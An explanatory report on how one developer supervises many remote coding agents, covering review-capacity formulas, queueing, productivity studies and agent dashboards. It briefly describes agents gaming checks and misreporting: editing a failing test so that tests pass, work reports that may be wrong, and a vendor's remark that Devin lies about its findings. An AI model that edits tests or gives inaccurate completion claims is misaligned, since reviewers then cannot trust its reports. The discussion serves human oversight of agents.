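# Supervising many remote coding agents: deciding what needs review and checking claims of completion

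## What a remote coding agent does, from assignment to pull request

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work in steps. It reads files, edits them, runs commands, and uses the output to choose the next step. Many coding agents run in an editor or terminal on the developer's own computer, where the developer can watch them work. A remote agent runs on a cloud machine, out of the developer's sight, and returns its work later. Several companies sell remote agents. Cursor, which makes a code editor, offers cloud agents, and Cognition offers Devin. GitHub, where software teams store and review code, offers Copilot cloud agent and also runs agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Tag takes assignments in the chat program Slack.

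This section follows one small, invented job from start to finish to show what such an agent leaves for a person to do. A company's web app has a page that lists invoices, and its customers want to download that list as a CSV file, a plain-text table that spreadsheet programs can open.

### The assignment

The developer types a prompt asking the agent to add an "Export CSV" button to the invoices page that exports whatever the user currently sees, and to test it with the demo account. The developer then does something else.

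That prompt is also the specification, the statement of what the finished work must do, including its acceptance criteria (conditions that can be checked as met or not met). This one contains a single usable criterion, that the file should match what the user sees, and omits others the developer would insist on. For example, a customer name containing a comma must not split into two columns, and a user must not be able to download another company's invoices by changing a number in the web address. The agent may not think of these, and "done" will mean that it has finished the job as it understood it.

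Real prompts can be more careful. In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins print one that Cursor's staff gave to a cloud agent working on the company's plugin marketplace. The staff asked for a link to the source code beside every component of a plugin, specified which file each kind of link should lead to, and named a plugin to test on.

Sometimes an agent starts without anyone typing a prompt. GitHub's *About agent management* describes automations that start an agent on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue (a bug report or request on a project's page). When an issue starts the agent, its text has to serve as the specification, even if the person who wrote it was writing for a human reader.

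### Inside the machine

The service starts a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software on a cloud provider's hardware, and copies the repository (the project's code and its history) onto it. For a large codebase, GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that starting a single agent can involve up to 10 GB of data and more than 30 seconds of setup, though GitLab sells a product to address this. The app also needs things like passwords and settings. *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale* (2026), by Pesok of Cognition, reports that Devin often needs help with these at first. Devin can ask for credentials, and a person can take over its desktop to enter a one-time login code. Devin then saves the configuration, and later sessions boot from a snapshot.

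A session is one agent's run on one assigned task, with its log, files and branch. The branch is a separate line of changes in the repository, so the agent's changes there do not affect the main version of the app until somebody merges them.

The agent then works in a loop. The model picks an action, the software around it carries out the action on the machine, and the model uses the output to pick the next one. For the CSV button, the agent might search the code for the invoices page, find the function that fetches the rows, write a new one that turns rows into CSV text, and add the button. It runs the project's existing tests. One fails because the new code writes dates in the wrong format for the test, so the agent fixes the code. It could instead edit the test, which would leave the date format unchanged but could look the same to someone who sees only that the tests pass. The agent then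 starts the app, logs in with the demo account, clicks the button and opens the file. The session log records all of this.

The Cursor session was similar, by Nelle and Robbins's account. The agent built the links, then recorded itself clicking through them on the test plugin. The marketplace page was behind a feature flag (a switch that hides a feature from users), so the agent bypassed the flag for its test and restored it before handing over the work. It then rebased its branch (moved its changes on top of the newest main version), resolved the conflicts with other people's edits, and squashed everything into a single commit, or saved change.

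A vendor picked this session, and it went well, but the change to the flag is still worth examining. Someone who reads only the final commit can't tell that the agent ever changed it. That seems harmless here. If the agent had forgotten to restore the flag, the bypass would have been in the commit, where a reader could find it. But if an agent tests something slightly different from what it delivers, the commit may not show the difference.

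### What comes back

The agent sends its branch to the shared repository and opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others check and then accept (merge) or reject. The main part of the pull request is the diff, which lists every line added or removed. The diff for the CSV button might contain 120 lines across five files.

The pull request also triggers continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on every proposed change. Samsara (2022), a company that keeps its code in one big repository, gives a typical list: tests of its web pages and its Go and Python code, checks that each service still builds, and linters, which flag sloppy or suspicious code. Its engineers also wasted time debugging and retrying failed runs, so a failure is not always caused by the change. If CI passes for the CSV button, the app builds and the old tests still pass. CI checks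 whether the file matches the user's filters only if someone, probably the agent, wrote a test for that.

Teams can add CI checks for a particular goal, such as speed. In August 2026, Anthropic engineers spent two weeks making claude.ai faster, with Claude finding the bottlenecks and writing the fixes. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026), timings were too noisy to determine whether a change should pass, so Claude counted processor instructions instead. A CI check then failed any change that raised the count on one heavily used stretch of code.

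The agent submits a work report with the diff, giving its own account of what it changed, tested and achieved. For the CSV button, it might write only, "Added an export button to the invoices page. The export respects the active filters. All tests pass." A completion claim is a statement in a work report that the task, or part of it, is done and works. The developer can confirm from the diff in half a minute that the button exists, but checking that the export respects the filters requires running the app or reading the code carefully. Nobody watched the tests run, and "all tests pass" doesn't specify which tests ran or whether the agent edited any of them first.

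Products now attach screenshots or recordings to support the agent's report, but the report can still be wrong. Pesok writes on the vendor's blog that Devin "will lie less about its findings" because of a change to how it tests its work.

On GitHub, a person can then approve and merge the pull request or ask for further improvements. Merging adds the CSV button to the main version of the code. Deployment, which makes the button available to customers, can be a separate step with further tests in between.

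### What changes when the agent leaves the developer's machine

A local agent can also do all of these steps, including editing files, running tests and writing a summary at the end. Remote and local agents differ in how many can run and how much of their work the developer sees.

A laptop can run only a few agents at once because, as Nelle and Robbins write, local agents compete with each other and with the developer for the computer's resources. Giving each agent a separate virtual machine removes that limit, though one person may still be unable to keep track of them all. Pesok describes engineers who run 10 to 20 Devins in parallel, each with its own running copy of the app. During Anthropic's two-week sprint, more than 150 threads were running at one point.

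The developer also stops watching the agent work. Someone watching a local agent notices things without trying, such as that it struggled with the date format for ten minutes or never opened the file it exported. GitHub offers the same information in live logs of remote sessions, but the developer handed off the job to avoid following along, and hardly anyone will read the logs with fifteen sessions open. So the developer sees the final code and the agent's account of how it got there.

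Nelle and Robbins argue that an agent with its own machine can keep working until it has validated its output, instead of handing over a first attempt. One of Cursor's agents spent 45 minutes on a walkthrough of the company's documentation site, testing the search, the menus and the theme switch. Few developers would give up their own screen for that. A remote agent's pull request may well be in better shape than a local first draft, although Nelle and Robbins offer only examples of this and no comparison. The developer will also have seen less of the work that went into it.

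### What the person still decides

Three decisions stay with the developer: when to step in, whether to believe "done", and how closely to read the change.

A developer on GitHub can step in before the session ends by sending the running agent a steering message, which doesn't stop it, and pays for each message in credits. Sometimes the agent prompts this by asking a question, such as whether the export should include cancelled invoices. An agent that has misread the job and asks nothing is harder to deal with, because the session still shows "running", as it would if all were well. For example, the agent might take "whatever the user currently sees" to mean the 25 rows on the first page of results, when the developer meant every invoice that matches the filters.

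Half an hour later the status changes to "done". This shows only that the agent stopped and treated the job as finished. The developer can accept the work report without checking it, watch the recording, wait for CI, or open the app and export a list of more than 25 invoices. That last test would expose the mistake within a minute. The recording might not, because the export would look correct if the demo account had only twelve invoices.

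A feature can also work and still be badly or dangerously built, so how closely to read its code is a separate decision. With the CSV button, a sensible developer would carefully read the lines that determine whose invoices end up in the file and skim the ones that position the button. Some teams no longer read code line by line. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* quotes the seven-person team that rebuilt Anthropic's source control, the system that stores a company's code and records every change to it. The team still reviews every change request for that system, but looks at the intent of the change rather than each line.

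People also approved every change in the claude.ai sprint, where the team merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks, or over 200 a day. Help Net Security does not say how many engineers shared this work, so we can't tell whether they spent seconds or minutes reviewing each change. The team says none of the changes caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. Approvals were not the only protection, because the team also kept risky changes behind feature flags and tried the riskiest on employees first.

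### How much code already arrives this way

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell coding agents and use them heavily. Nelle and Robbins report that after about a month of internal use at Cursor, agents in cloud sandboxes created more than 30% of the pull requests the company merged. Pesok writes that May 2026 was the first time more Devin sessions at Cognition started asynchronously, triggered by an event, a schedule or another Devin, than interactively. Pesok gives no percentage, and not every session leads to a merged pull request.

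Anthropic's numbers are the most dramatic and need the most careful reading. In an engineering post of 13 October 2026, which Willison (2026) quotes on his programming blog, the company wrote that it averaged around 2,500 merged code changes per day in May and merged over 30,000 per day as of September. On its engineering page, Anthropic describes this as more than tenfold growth. But Willison describes a chart in the post that shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The company therefore seems to compare its best day in September with a monthly average for May. The early September level was closer to seven times the May average, which is still a large increase in four months.

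These totals also cover every merged change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code as of May. The prospectus for the company's stock-market listing claims more than 90% of code contributions for September, but Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus never defines a contribution and that no third party has verified the internal metrics. Neither percentage separates remote agents from local ones. The closest figure to such a split covers only the team that makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to Willison, Claude Tag, which works from Slack, lands 65% of that team's product engineering pull requests.

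The evidence from outside these companies is less direct. Willison describes charts showing that merged pull requests across GitHub tripled in under a year, to 220 million a month. He attributes the increase to coding agents, but the charts count all merged pull requests, whether or not an agent wrote them.

At Anthropic's volume, the usual practice of running CI before merging starts to break down. A merge queue that locks the whole repository does not work when thousands of changes merge in parallel, according to @IT's Japanese account of the engineering post, *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*. Anthropic therefore focuses on automated tests after the merge and before deployment, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts. Infobae reports that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the peak day averaged between five and six merged changes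 per employee, across all jobs.

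## How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers worked on this question long before coding agents existed, and they arrived at a short formula. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works usefully while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is the attention it then needs before a person can leave it alone again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out:

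fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a similar equation based on how long a robot stays active. They measure activity time and fan-out, then use the equation to infer how much effort the interaction took.

Suppose a remote agent runs for 40 minutes before it needs the developer, who then spends eight minutes answering its question or writing the next prompt. During those 40 minutes, the developer can give eight minutes to each of five other agents. The limit is therefore 40/8 + 1, or six agents, which leaves the developer no free time.

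Those eight minutes don't include reading the finished code. If each result also needs 20 minutes of review, IT rises to 28 minutes and the limit falls to about 2.4 agents. One person can then manage two agents but not three, because three would need 84 minutes of attention in every 68-minute cycle.

The formula also helps us interpret claims about large fleets, such as the claim that Cognition engineers run 10 to 20 Devins in parallel. If each task needs 28 minutes of attention, each agent would have to run unattended for more than four hours in a fleet of ten, and almost nine hours in a fleet of twenty. If the sessions last only 40 minutes, the engineer has between two and four and a half minutes for each one. We can't tell from the number of open sessions whether the agents are running for hours or the engineer is giving each one only a few minutes.

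### What the formula leaves out

Olsen and Goodrich knew that neglect time (NT) is hard to measure. A robot driving quickly toward its target can look effective while it is entering a dead end and making negative progress. Similarly, the agent that exports 25 invoices when the developer wanted all of them may run for 40 minutes without asking for anything, but its useful neglect time ended when it misread the prompt.

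NT and IT also affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and can then work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions takes so long that the operator gains nothing. A developer who writes a two-page specification to get a longer unattended run makes the same trade. A person who doesn't trust the robot also steps in sooner.

Slowing a robot down also increases its neglect time, so fan-out is a poor measure of output. A developer who spends 28 minutes on each task can finish at most 2.1 tasks an hour, however many agents are running. With slower agents, the developer could supervise more of them but would finish the same amount of work.

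Interaction time (IT) is hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich point out that most of the effort is mental, and an observer can't tell whether an operator is thinking about the robot or daydreaming. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, had a similar problem in an experiment on developer productivity, and considers its measurements of time spent per task unreliable for developers who use several agents at once. The 8 and 20 minutes used here are therefore illustrations, and a team would have to find its own numbers.

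### Time an agent spends waiting

The basic formula assumes that the person responds the moment a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT) for operators of several drones:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A drone can wait because the operator is busy with another drone, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulation where 12 participants each supervised four drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew their planned routes, and the participants replanned when targets or threats changed. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed them.

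Under the heavier workload, including these waits cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The cut was 36% for the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. A version that recommended schedule changes did badly because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and stopped noticing the drones. Only three participants used each version, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. Cummings and Mitchell also offer their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction.

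In the coding example, an average wait of ten minutes cuts the limit from six agents to 3.2, or from 2.4 to about two once review is included. But the correction fits coding agents less well than drones because it treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That makes sense when a drone is circling over a threat, but a finished pull request can usually sit for an hour without harm. A developer who doesn't mind idle agents can therefore run more than the corrected formula allows.

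Waiting still causes problems. While a branch waits, other people's changes go into the main version, so the branch may develop conflicts, and the developer gradually forgets what the task was about. An agent that stopped after five minutes with a question about cancelled invoices also does no work until the developer answers.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Someone supervising as many agents as the formula allows is busy 100% of the time. If the 70% figure also applies to developers, which nobody in these studies tested, the limit of six falls to about four, and the limit of 2.4 falls to 1.7.

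### Finished work as a queue

Capacity formulas give a number of agents, but a developer with too many agents mostly experiences a growing list of results to review. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for the average time a result waits before its review starts:

mean wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

S is the average review time, and the workload ρ (rho) is the share of the reviewer's available time that the arriving work would fill. With 20-minute reviews and two results an hour, ρ is 40/60, or two thirds, and the mean wait is 40 minutes. At 2.7 results an hour, about a third more, ρ is 0.9 and the mean wait is three hours, more than four times as long. At three an hour, the reviewer has no spare time to catch up after a slow review, and the backlog grows without limit.

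This example is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer does nothing else. A developer who also spends eight minutes prompting and steering each agent would need 56 minutes of every hour to keep up with two results.

The formula assumes that results arrive at random and independently, that one reviewer takes them in order, and that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review instead took exactly 20 minutes, the waits would halve, to 20 minutes and an hour and a half, but would still climb steeply as ρ approached 1.

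Coding agents also break the formula's other assumptions, which can make waits longer or shorter than predicted. Results often arrive in batches, because a developer starts ten sessions before lunch or schedules them to start overnight. Ten 20-minute reviews fill less than half of an eight-hour day, and the formula predicts a mean wait of about 14 minutes for that load. If all ten results are ready at once, the average wait is 90 minutes and the last result waits three hours.

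Rejected work lengthens the queue because it comes back for another review. If a quarter of reviews send the agent back to fix something, two new results an hour become 2.7 reviews an hour, and the mean wait for each review rises from 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes.

A developer who gives an agent a new task only after reviewing its last one can never have more unreviewed results than agents, so the queue stays short and agents sit idle while they wait for review. This limit doesn't apply when automations start agents whenever someone opens an issue, or when colleagues send their pull requests to the same reviewer.

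### What happened when pull requests doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a field test, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an anonymous mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI.

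Early adopters already produced more than other developers, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They accounted for company-wide trends by comparing these changes with those of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He et al. attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, though they are more confident that AI raised the number than about how much. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

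Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. In the queue formula, doubling the load of a reviewer who was 45% busy raises the mean wait elevenfold. The company's delays grew far less than that. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge, among merged pull requests, peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell.

It fell because people stopped reviewing so much of the code:

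| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For merged pull requests that got a written human review, the 90% figure rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work bypasses it. The pattern could also partly reflect company policy, since late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

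The load in this study was also much lighter than in the queue example, which had two pull requests arriving an hour. Developers opened an average of 2.5 pull requests per active day in April 2026, which is 50 minutes of review a day at 20 minutes each. But reviewers also have their own work to do. If someone sets aside an hour a day for reviewing, those 50 minutes take up 83% of it, so a team can have a review bottleneck while its reviewers spend most of the day on other things.

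He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality with the thinner review. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. After merging a pull request labelled as AI-authored, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, although the share left unmerged grew from 9% to 15%.

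This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A high merge rate means less when approval has become easier, and teams don't always revert bad changes. The data didn't include incidents or long-term maintenance costs. It also covered few remote agents, because developers mostly used Cursor and Claude Code, and the company introduced its own agents near the end of the study. Developers see less of a remote agent's work before they review it, so 20 minutes could easily be too low.

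### From code written to software released

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed work past the pull request using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how the two changed.

Using all three generations of tools (autocomplete, local agents and remote agents) raised commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. Local agents alone raised lines of code by 741% and releases by about 20%.

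Demirer and colleagues measured how remote agents affected commits and pull requests, but did not measure their effect on releases. The agents' own work added 33.6% to a developer's usual number of commits and 71.8% to the number of pull requests, so they added proportionally more to the stage that a person has to review. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that these agents can't release software directly. Comparing 180% more commits with 30% more releases is therefore slightly unfair, because remote agents' work counts toward the first number but can't count toward the second. Without remote agents, the comparison is 140% more commits against 30% more releases, which is still a large gap.

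Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with effort at the current one, and AI output that needs review counts only to the extent that someone has reviewed it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, so extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort that turns it into a product.

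An elasticity below 1 caps the gains. Suppose that at some stage a 1% increase in incoming work raises output by 0.5% while human effort stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.25, even an unlimited supply of incoming work would raise that stage's output by only 26%. The 0.5% is illustrative, but any value below 1% gives a finite cap. The calculation leaves out people's ability to move their effort to the stage that needs it.

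The bottleneck explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish that review is the bottleneck. Releases also depend on testing, design and deciding what to build, and some teams may not want to release more often. Agents also write wordier code, which inflates the line counts. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total use, so some of the extra software may have had little value.

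Alfonso Graziano, AI technical lead at the software developer Nearform, described a similar problem to LeadDev, a trade publication for engineering managers. He said his industry is generating more code without automatically delivering more value, and that AI can shift where work gets stuck. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) places the bottleneck in "everything after the code". Its headline goes too far, since the study it relies on did find more releases.

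### What would raise the limit

A developer can try to let agents run longer, make each review cheaper, or review fewer results. Here is what each would do to the earlier example, where the developer spends eight minutes steering and 20 reviewing:

| Change | Unattended run | Attention per task | Agents | Tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 min | 28 min | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Runs three times as long | 120 min | 28 min | 5.3 | 2.1 |
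| Reviews take half as long | 40 min | 18 min | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Half the results get no review | 40 min | 18 min | 3.2 | 3.3 |

When agents run longer, one developer can supervise more of them but doesn't finish more tasks, so longer runs help only if each task accomplishes more. Bigger tasks usually produce bigger diffs, which take longer to review. Longer runs do help if an agent spends the extra time testing its work and fixing the problems it finds, because the developer gets a better result in a diff of the same size.

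Shortening reviews has a much larger effect. Cutting them from 20 minutes to 10 at 2.7 results an hour reduces the mean wait from three hours to about eight minutes. But the shorter reviews have to catch the same problems. Approving without comment also takes little time, and the formulas give the same wait for it as for a good review that a clear test report made equally fast.

Teams can also add reviewers. A second person sharing the same queue of 20-minute reviews would cut the three-hour wait to about five minutes. Demirer makes a similar recommendation in Eastwood's article, to move people toward the later stages of development, where work piles up. Adding reviewers increases how much the team can handle without changing each person's limit.

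In the table, reviewing only some changes saves as much attention as halving every review. The company that He and colleagues studied ended up reviewing selectively on a large scale. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review. Otherwise the choice depends on how busy the reviewer is that day.

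## How a dashboard shows which running agents need a person

A developer with fifteen sessions open can't follow fifteen logs, so agent products reduce each log to a word or a colored dot. An attention signal is any sign in an interface that a session needs a person, such as a question, an error, a stall or a finished result. Good signals save the developer from checking on agents that are fine and shorten the time an agent is stuck unnoticed. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, waits that the operator hadn't noticed lasted more than seven times as long as waits for a busy operator.

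### From a log to a state

The software that runs an agent records an event whenever something happens, such as when the model writes a message, a command starts or returns an error, the agent asks for permission, or the agent ends its turn (everything it does between one message from the person and the next). Work on the CSV button might produce several hundred events. The dashboard has to pick out the few that matter to someone deciding whether to open the session.

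Agent view, a screen in Anthropic's Claude Code released as a research preview in May 2026, shows in detail how a dashboard can identify the agents that need a person. It lists sessions running on the developer's own machine, while a separate feature, Projects, is for parallel sessions in the cloud. But a cloud dashboard has to make the same distinctions between sessions, and most of the difficulty is in making them.

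Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* lists six states: working, needs input, idle, completed, failed and stopped. Idle means the session has nothing to do, and stopped usually means the user ended it. The table below covers the other four states, plus stalling, which agent view doesn't list as a separate state.

| State | What triggers it | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
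| Running | The model is writing, or a command is running | The surrounding software, which tracks both |
| Waiting for input | The agent asks a question or needs permission for an action | The agent for a question, the software for a permission prompt |
| Failed | The session ends with an error | The software |
| Stalled | Nothing useful has happened for too long | Nobody reports it, so a timer, a model or a person has to infer it |
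| Done | The agent ends its turn and needs nothing to continue | The agent, which decides when to stop |

In agent view, the software always writes the state. Anthropic warns that if a session writes its own value to the state file, the next update will overwrite it. So an agent can't set its state directly, but it can still affect it by asking a question or stopping.

A row marked "Working" can look the same whether the agent is making progress or stuck on a test command that hangs, because the hung command is still running. The time at the edge of the row counts from when the session was created, so an agent showing one hour may have been stuck for 55 minutes. The row also has a one-line summary. During a turn, agent view updates this line from the agent's latest output at most every 15 seconds, and a small language model rewrites it every few minutes. Because the summary is based on the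 agent's own account, it can seem sensible even when the agent has misunderstood the job.

Permission prompts are easier to detect than questions, because the software opens the prompt and tracks whether anyone has answered, while a question appears only if the agent decides to ask one. Anthropic separates "blocked", where the session can't continue without the person, from "done", where it has finished its turn and could take another instruction. Suppose the agent working on the CSV button ends with, "I left out cancelled invoices. Let me know if you want them included." The agent has finished its turn, so the session would probably count as done, even though the developer still has to decide whether to include those invoices.

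Replies to agents can also fail. Agent view lets the developer type a reply without opening the session, but Anthropic notes that such a reply doesn't answer a permission prompt. The message is queued while the session waits for the developer to open it and approve the action. Remote agents also depend on a network service that can fail. OpenAI's *Degraded Performance with Codex Cloud Tasks* (2026) records a problem on 8 May in which follow-up prompts to cloud sessions failed more often than usual for over an hour.

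The "failed" status describes the session and gives little information about the code. If a developer shuts down a laptop while a session is working, agent view later shows the session as failed, or as stopped if it last made progress more than 48 hours ago. When a session's process crashes during normal operation, a background service restarts it, so the crash may never show up as a failure. A failing test doesn't make the session failed either, since the agent can continue working or stop and report that it is finished. Agent view marks failed sessions with a red icon but puts them in the group labeled "Completed", below the working ones. It also folds rows that don't fit on the screen into a line such as "6 more", which can hide a failed session and its icon.

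A stall is the hardest state to detect because no event marks it. GitHub tells users that Copilot can look stuck for a while and then resume. A session that stays stuck on GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, times out after an hour. The service itself can also cause a delay. Pulsetic's *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6201* (2026) describes 52 minutes on 5 August when every newly submitted Copilot cloud job started late. GitHub lost no jobs and cleared the backlog by 13:00 UTC, so users didn't need to restart their delayed tasks.

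For sessions that are done, agent view adds information from outside the session by coloring the number of any linked pull request. Green means the automatic checks passed and no review is blocking the merge. Yellow means the pull request is waiting for checks or review, or that its checks failed, so a person can't tell from the color alone whether something broke. The group at the top of the list, "Ready for review", also includes pull requests with failing checks.

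### How GitHub and OpenAI do it differently

GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* announced a similar screen for remote agents in October 2025. The screen shows each task's status and puts the session log next to the changed files. A steering message takes effect once the agent's current tool call finishes, so if that call is a command that hangs, the message presumably has to wait.

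People who never open mission control can follow some of the agent's work in its pull request. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that Copilot opens a draft pull request within seconds of getting an issue, then updates the description with status messages as it works. GitHub also shows each session's length and how many tokens it has used. Tokens are the chunks of text that models process and customers pay for. A session that has used far more tokens than similar ones may be stuck, although a hard task would also use more.

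Claude Code and Copilot handle blocked network requests differently. If a Claude Code session needs to reach a website that its sandbox (the software that restricts what it can touch) doesn't allow, it can stop and appear under "Needs input". This interrupts the developer, who can fix the problem straight away. Copilot runs behind a firewall that blocks the request, and GitHub adds a warning to the pull request or a comment, with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Nobody has to be available, but the agent may work around a missing package for half an hour before anyone reads the warning.

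Copilot's pull requests can also need a person's attention without appearing to. When Copilot pushes code, GitHub doesn't run the project's Actions workflows, where many teams keep their CI checks, until someone clicks a button to approve the run. A developer who plans to look at the pull request after the checks pass could be waiting for checks that haven't started.

OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes an approval policy that determines when a local agent must stop and ask before acting. OpenAI also offers automatic approval review, in which a model examines eligible requests before they go ahead. It lists this feature for the app, the command line and the editor extension, but not for cloud sessions. If the model's approval replaces the person's, the developer gets fewer prompts but has to trust the model to catch dangerous requests. Scheduled Codex runs can also archive themselves,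 so a nightly check that found nothing need not add a row to the list.

### What developers watch for

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers in June 2026 about running several agents at once, then built a tool based on what they learned. They recruited the developers from their own research organization at Microsoft, and half were PhD interns. All had run parallel sessions at least ten times. The developers estimated that 45% of their coding now involved several sessions at once and 49% involved one.

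Eight of the 14 participants usually ran three sessions at once, and most participants' maximum was between three and eight. One participant described delegating small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions, which is the closest the study comes to remote agents.

Ten of the 14 developers arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance, for example by tiling terminal windows. They watched for a spinner to stop or a dot to quit blinking. They still often missed updates when they briefly turned away from a session. One developer compared the work to being "a quarterback across three sessions" and sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in one of them. The drone operators who stopped noticing their drones had the same problem.

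Four signals usually made these developers step in:

- The agent reported that it had finished.
- The agent asked for clarification.
- The session hit an error or bug.
- Something took much longer than expected, such as a three-minute deployment that was still running after ten.

Developers most consistently missed questions and errors, the two things that needed an immediate response. Questions may be easy to miss because a window where an agent has stopped to ask looks a lot like one where nothing is happening. The interviews don't show how often developers missed these or how much time they lost as a result.

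Long and colleagues group what the developers did into five practices, which they call PILOT:

- **Planning** means splitting the work into tasks and preparing what each agent needs to know.
- **Isolating** means keeping agents out of each other's files. One developer found that cleaning up after overlapping agents took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.
- **Logging** means writing down what each session was for and what it decided, because developers forgot. One couldn't remember or find the instructions for the first window by the time he or she returned to it.
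- **Observing** means getting every session's status into view.
- **Triaging** means deciding which session to attend to now.

The first two happen mostly before an agent starts, when there is nothing yet for an alert to report.

### The ParallelPilot tool

ParallelPilot runs in a browser next to the developer's usual terminal and editor. Its planner reads the tickets and the code, then draws a graph of how the tasks depend on each other, looking for tasks that need another task's output or would edit the same file. It proposes which agent should do each task and in what order, with three agents by default. In the paper's example, fixing the page numbers of a ticket list and adding a CSV export to it would both change the same file, so the planner schedules them one after the other.

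The logger saves everything the agents do at three levels of detail: the full record, a medium-length history of each session's decisions and progress, and a one-line summary for the dashboard. A small model writes the two shorter versions, so the developer doesn't have to interrupt an agent to ask for a recap.

The dashboard shows each task as a card under Done, Running Now or Next and refreshes about every 2.5 seconds. A larger model checks the raw logs for the same four signals from the interviews. If a session has been inactive for too long, has hit an error or has asked a question, its card blinks and shows a one-line explanation. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and prompts the developer to inspect the result. The card moves to Done only after the developer confirms it, so anyone looking at the board can tell which finished tasks a person has accepted.

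A model has an advantage over fixed rules for reading the logs because a question can appear anywhere in an agent's prose. But the model can also raise an alert for a healthy session or miss a stuck one, and Long and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

### What happened when developers used it

In August 2026, sixteen developers from the same company each worked on a small dating app and a small shopping app, with six tickets per app. They used ParallelPilot for one app and only GitHub Copilot for the other, with 20 minutes of coding time per app. The researchers varied which tool came first and which app went with it. Without ParallelPilot, participants could still open several sessions, plan with the agent and keep notes.

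| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Participants who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "Tracking every agent took mental effort" (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
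| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The 63% rise in tickets per minute is large for such a short session, and the true difference may be larger, because people who finished all six tickets early had nothing left to do. Participants also gave much higher ratings to their ability to notice when an agent needed them.

Participants who reported the biggest improvements in planning and coordination also had the biggest gains in tickets finished and in tickets per minute. Those who reported the biggest improvements in monitoring felt more efficient, but Long and colleagues found no significant link to the number of tickets they finished. Better planning may therefore have done more than better alerts to make people faster, but these are exploratory correlations among 16 people and can't settle the question. Consistent with this,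 six of the eight participants who used ParallelPilot first said they kept using what they had learned when they switched to Copilot alone, particularly by asking which tasks shared files. Some of the benefit may come from advice that doesn't need a dashboard.

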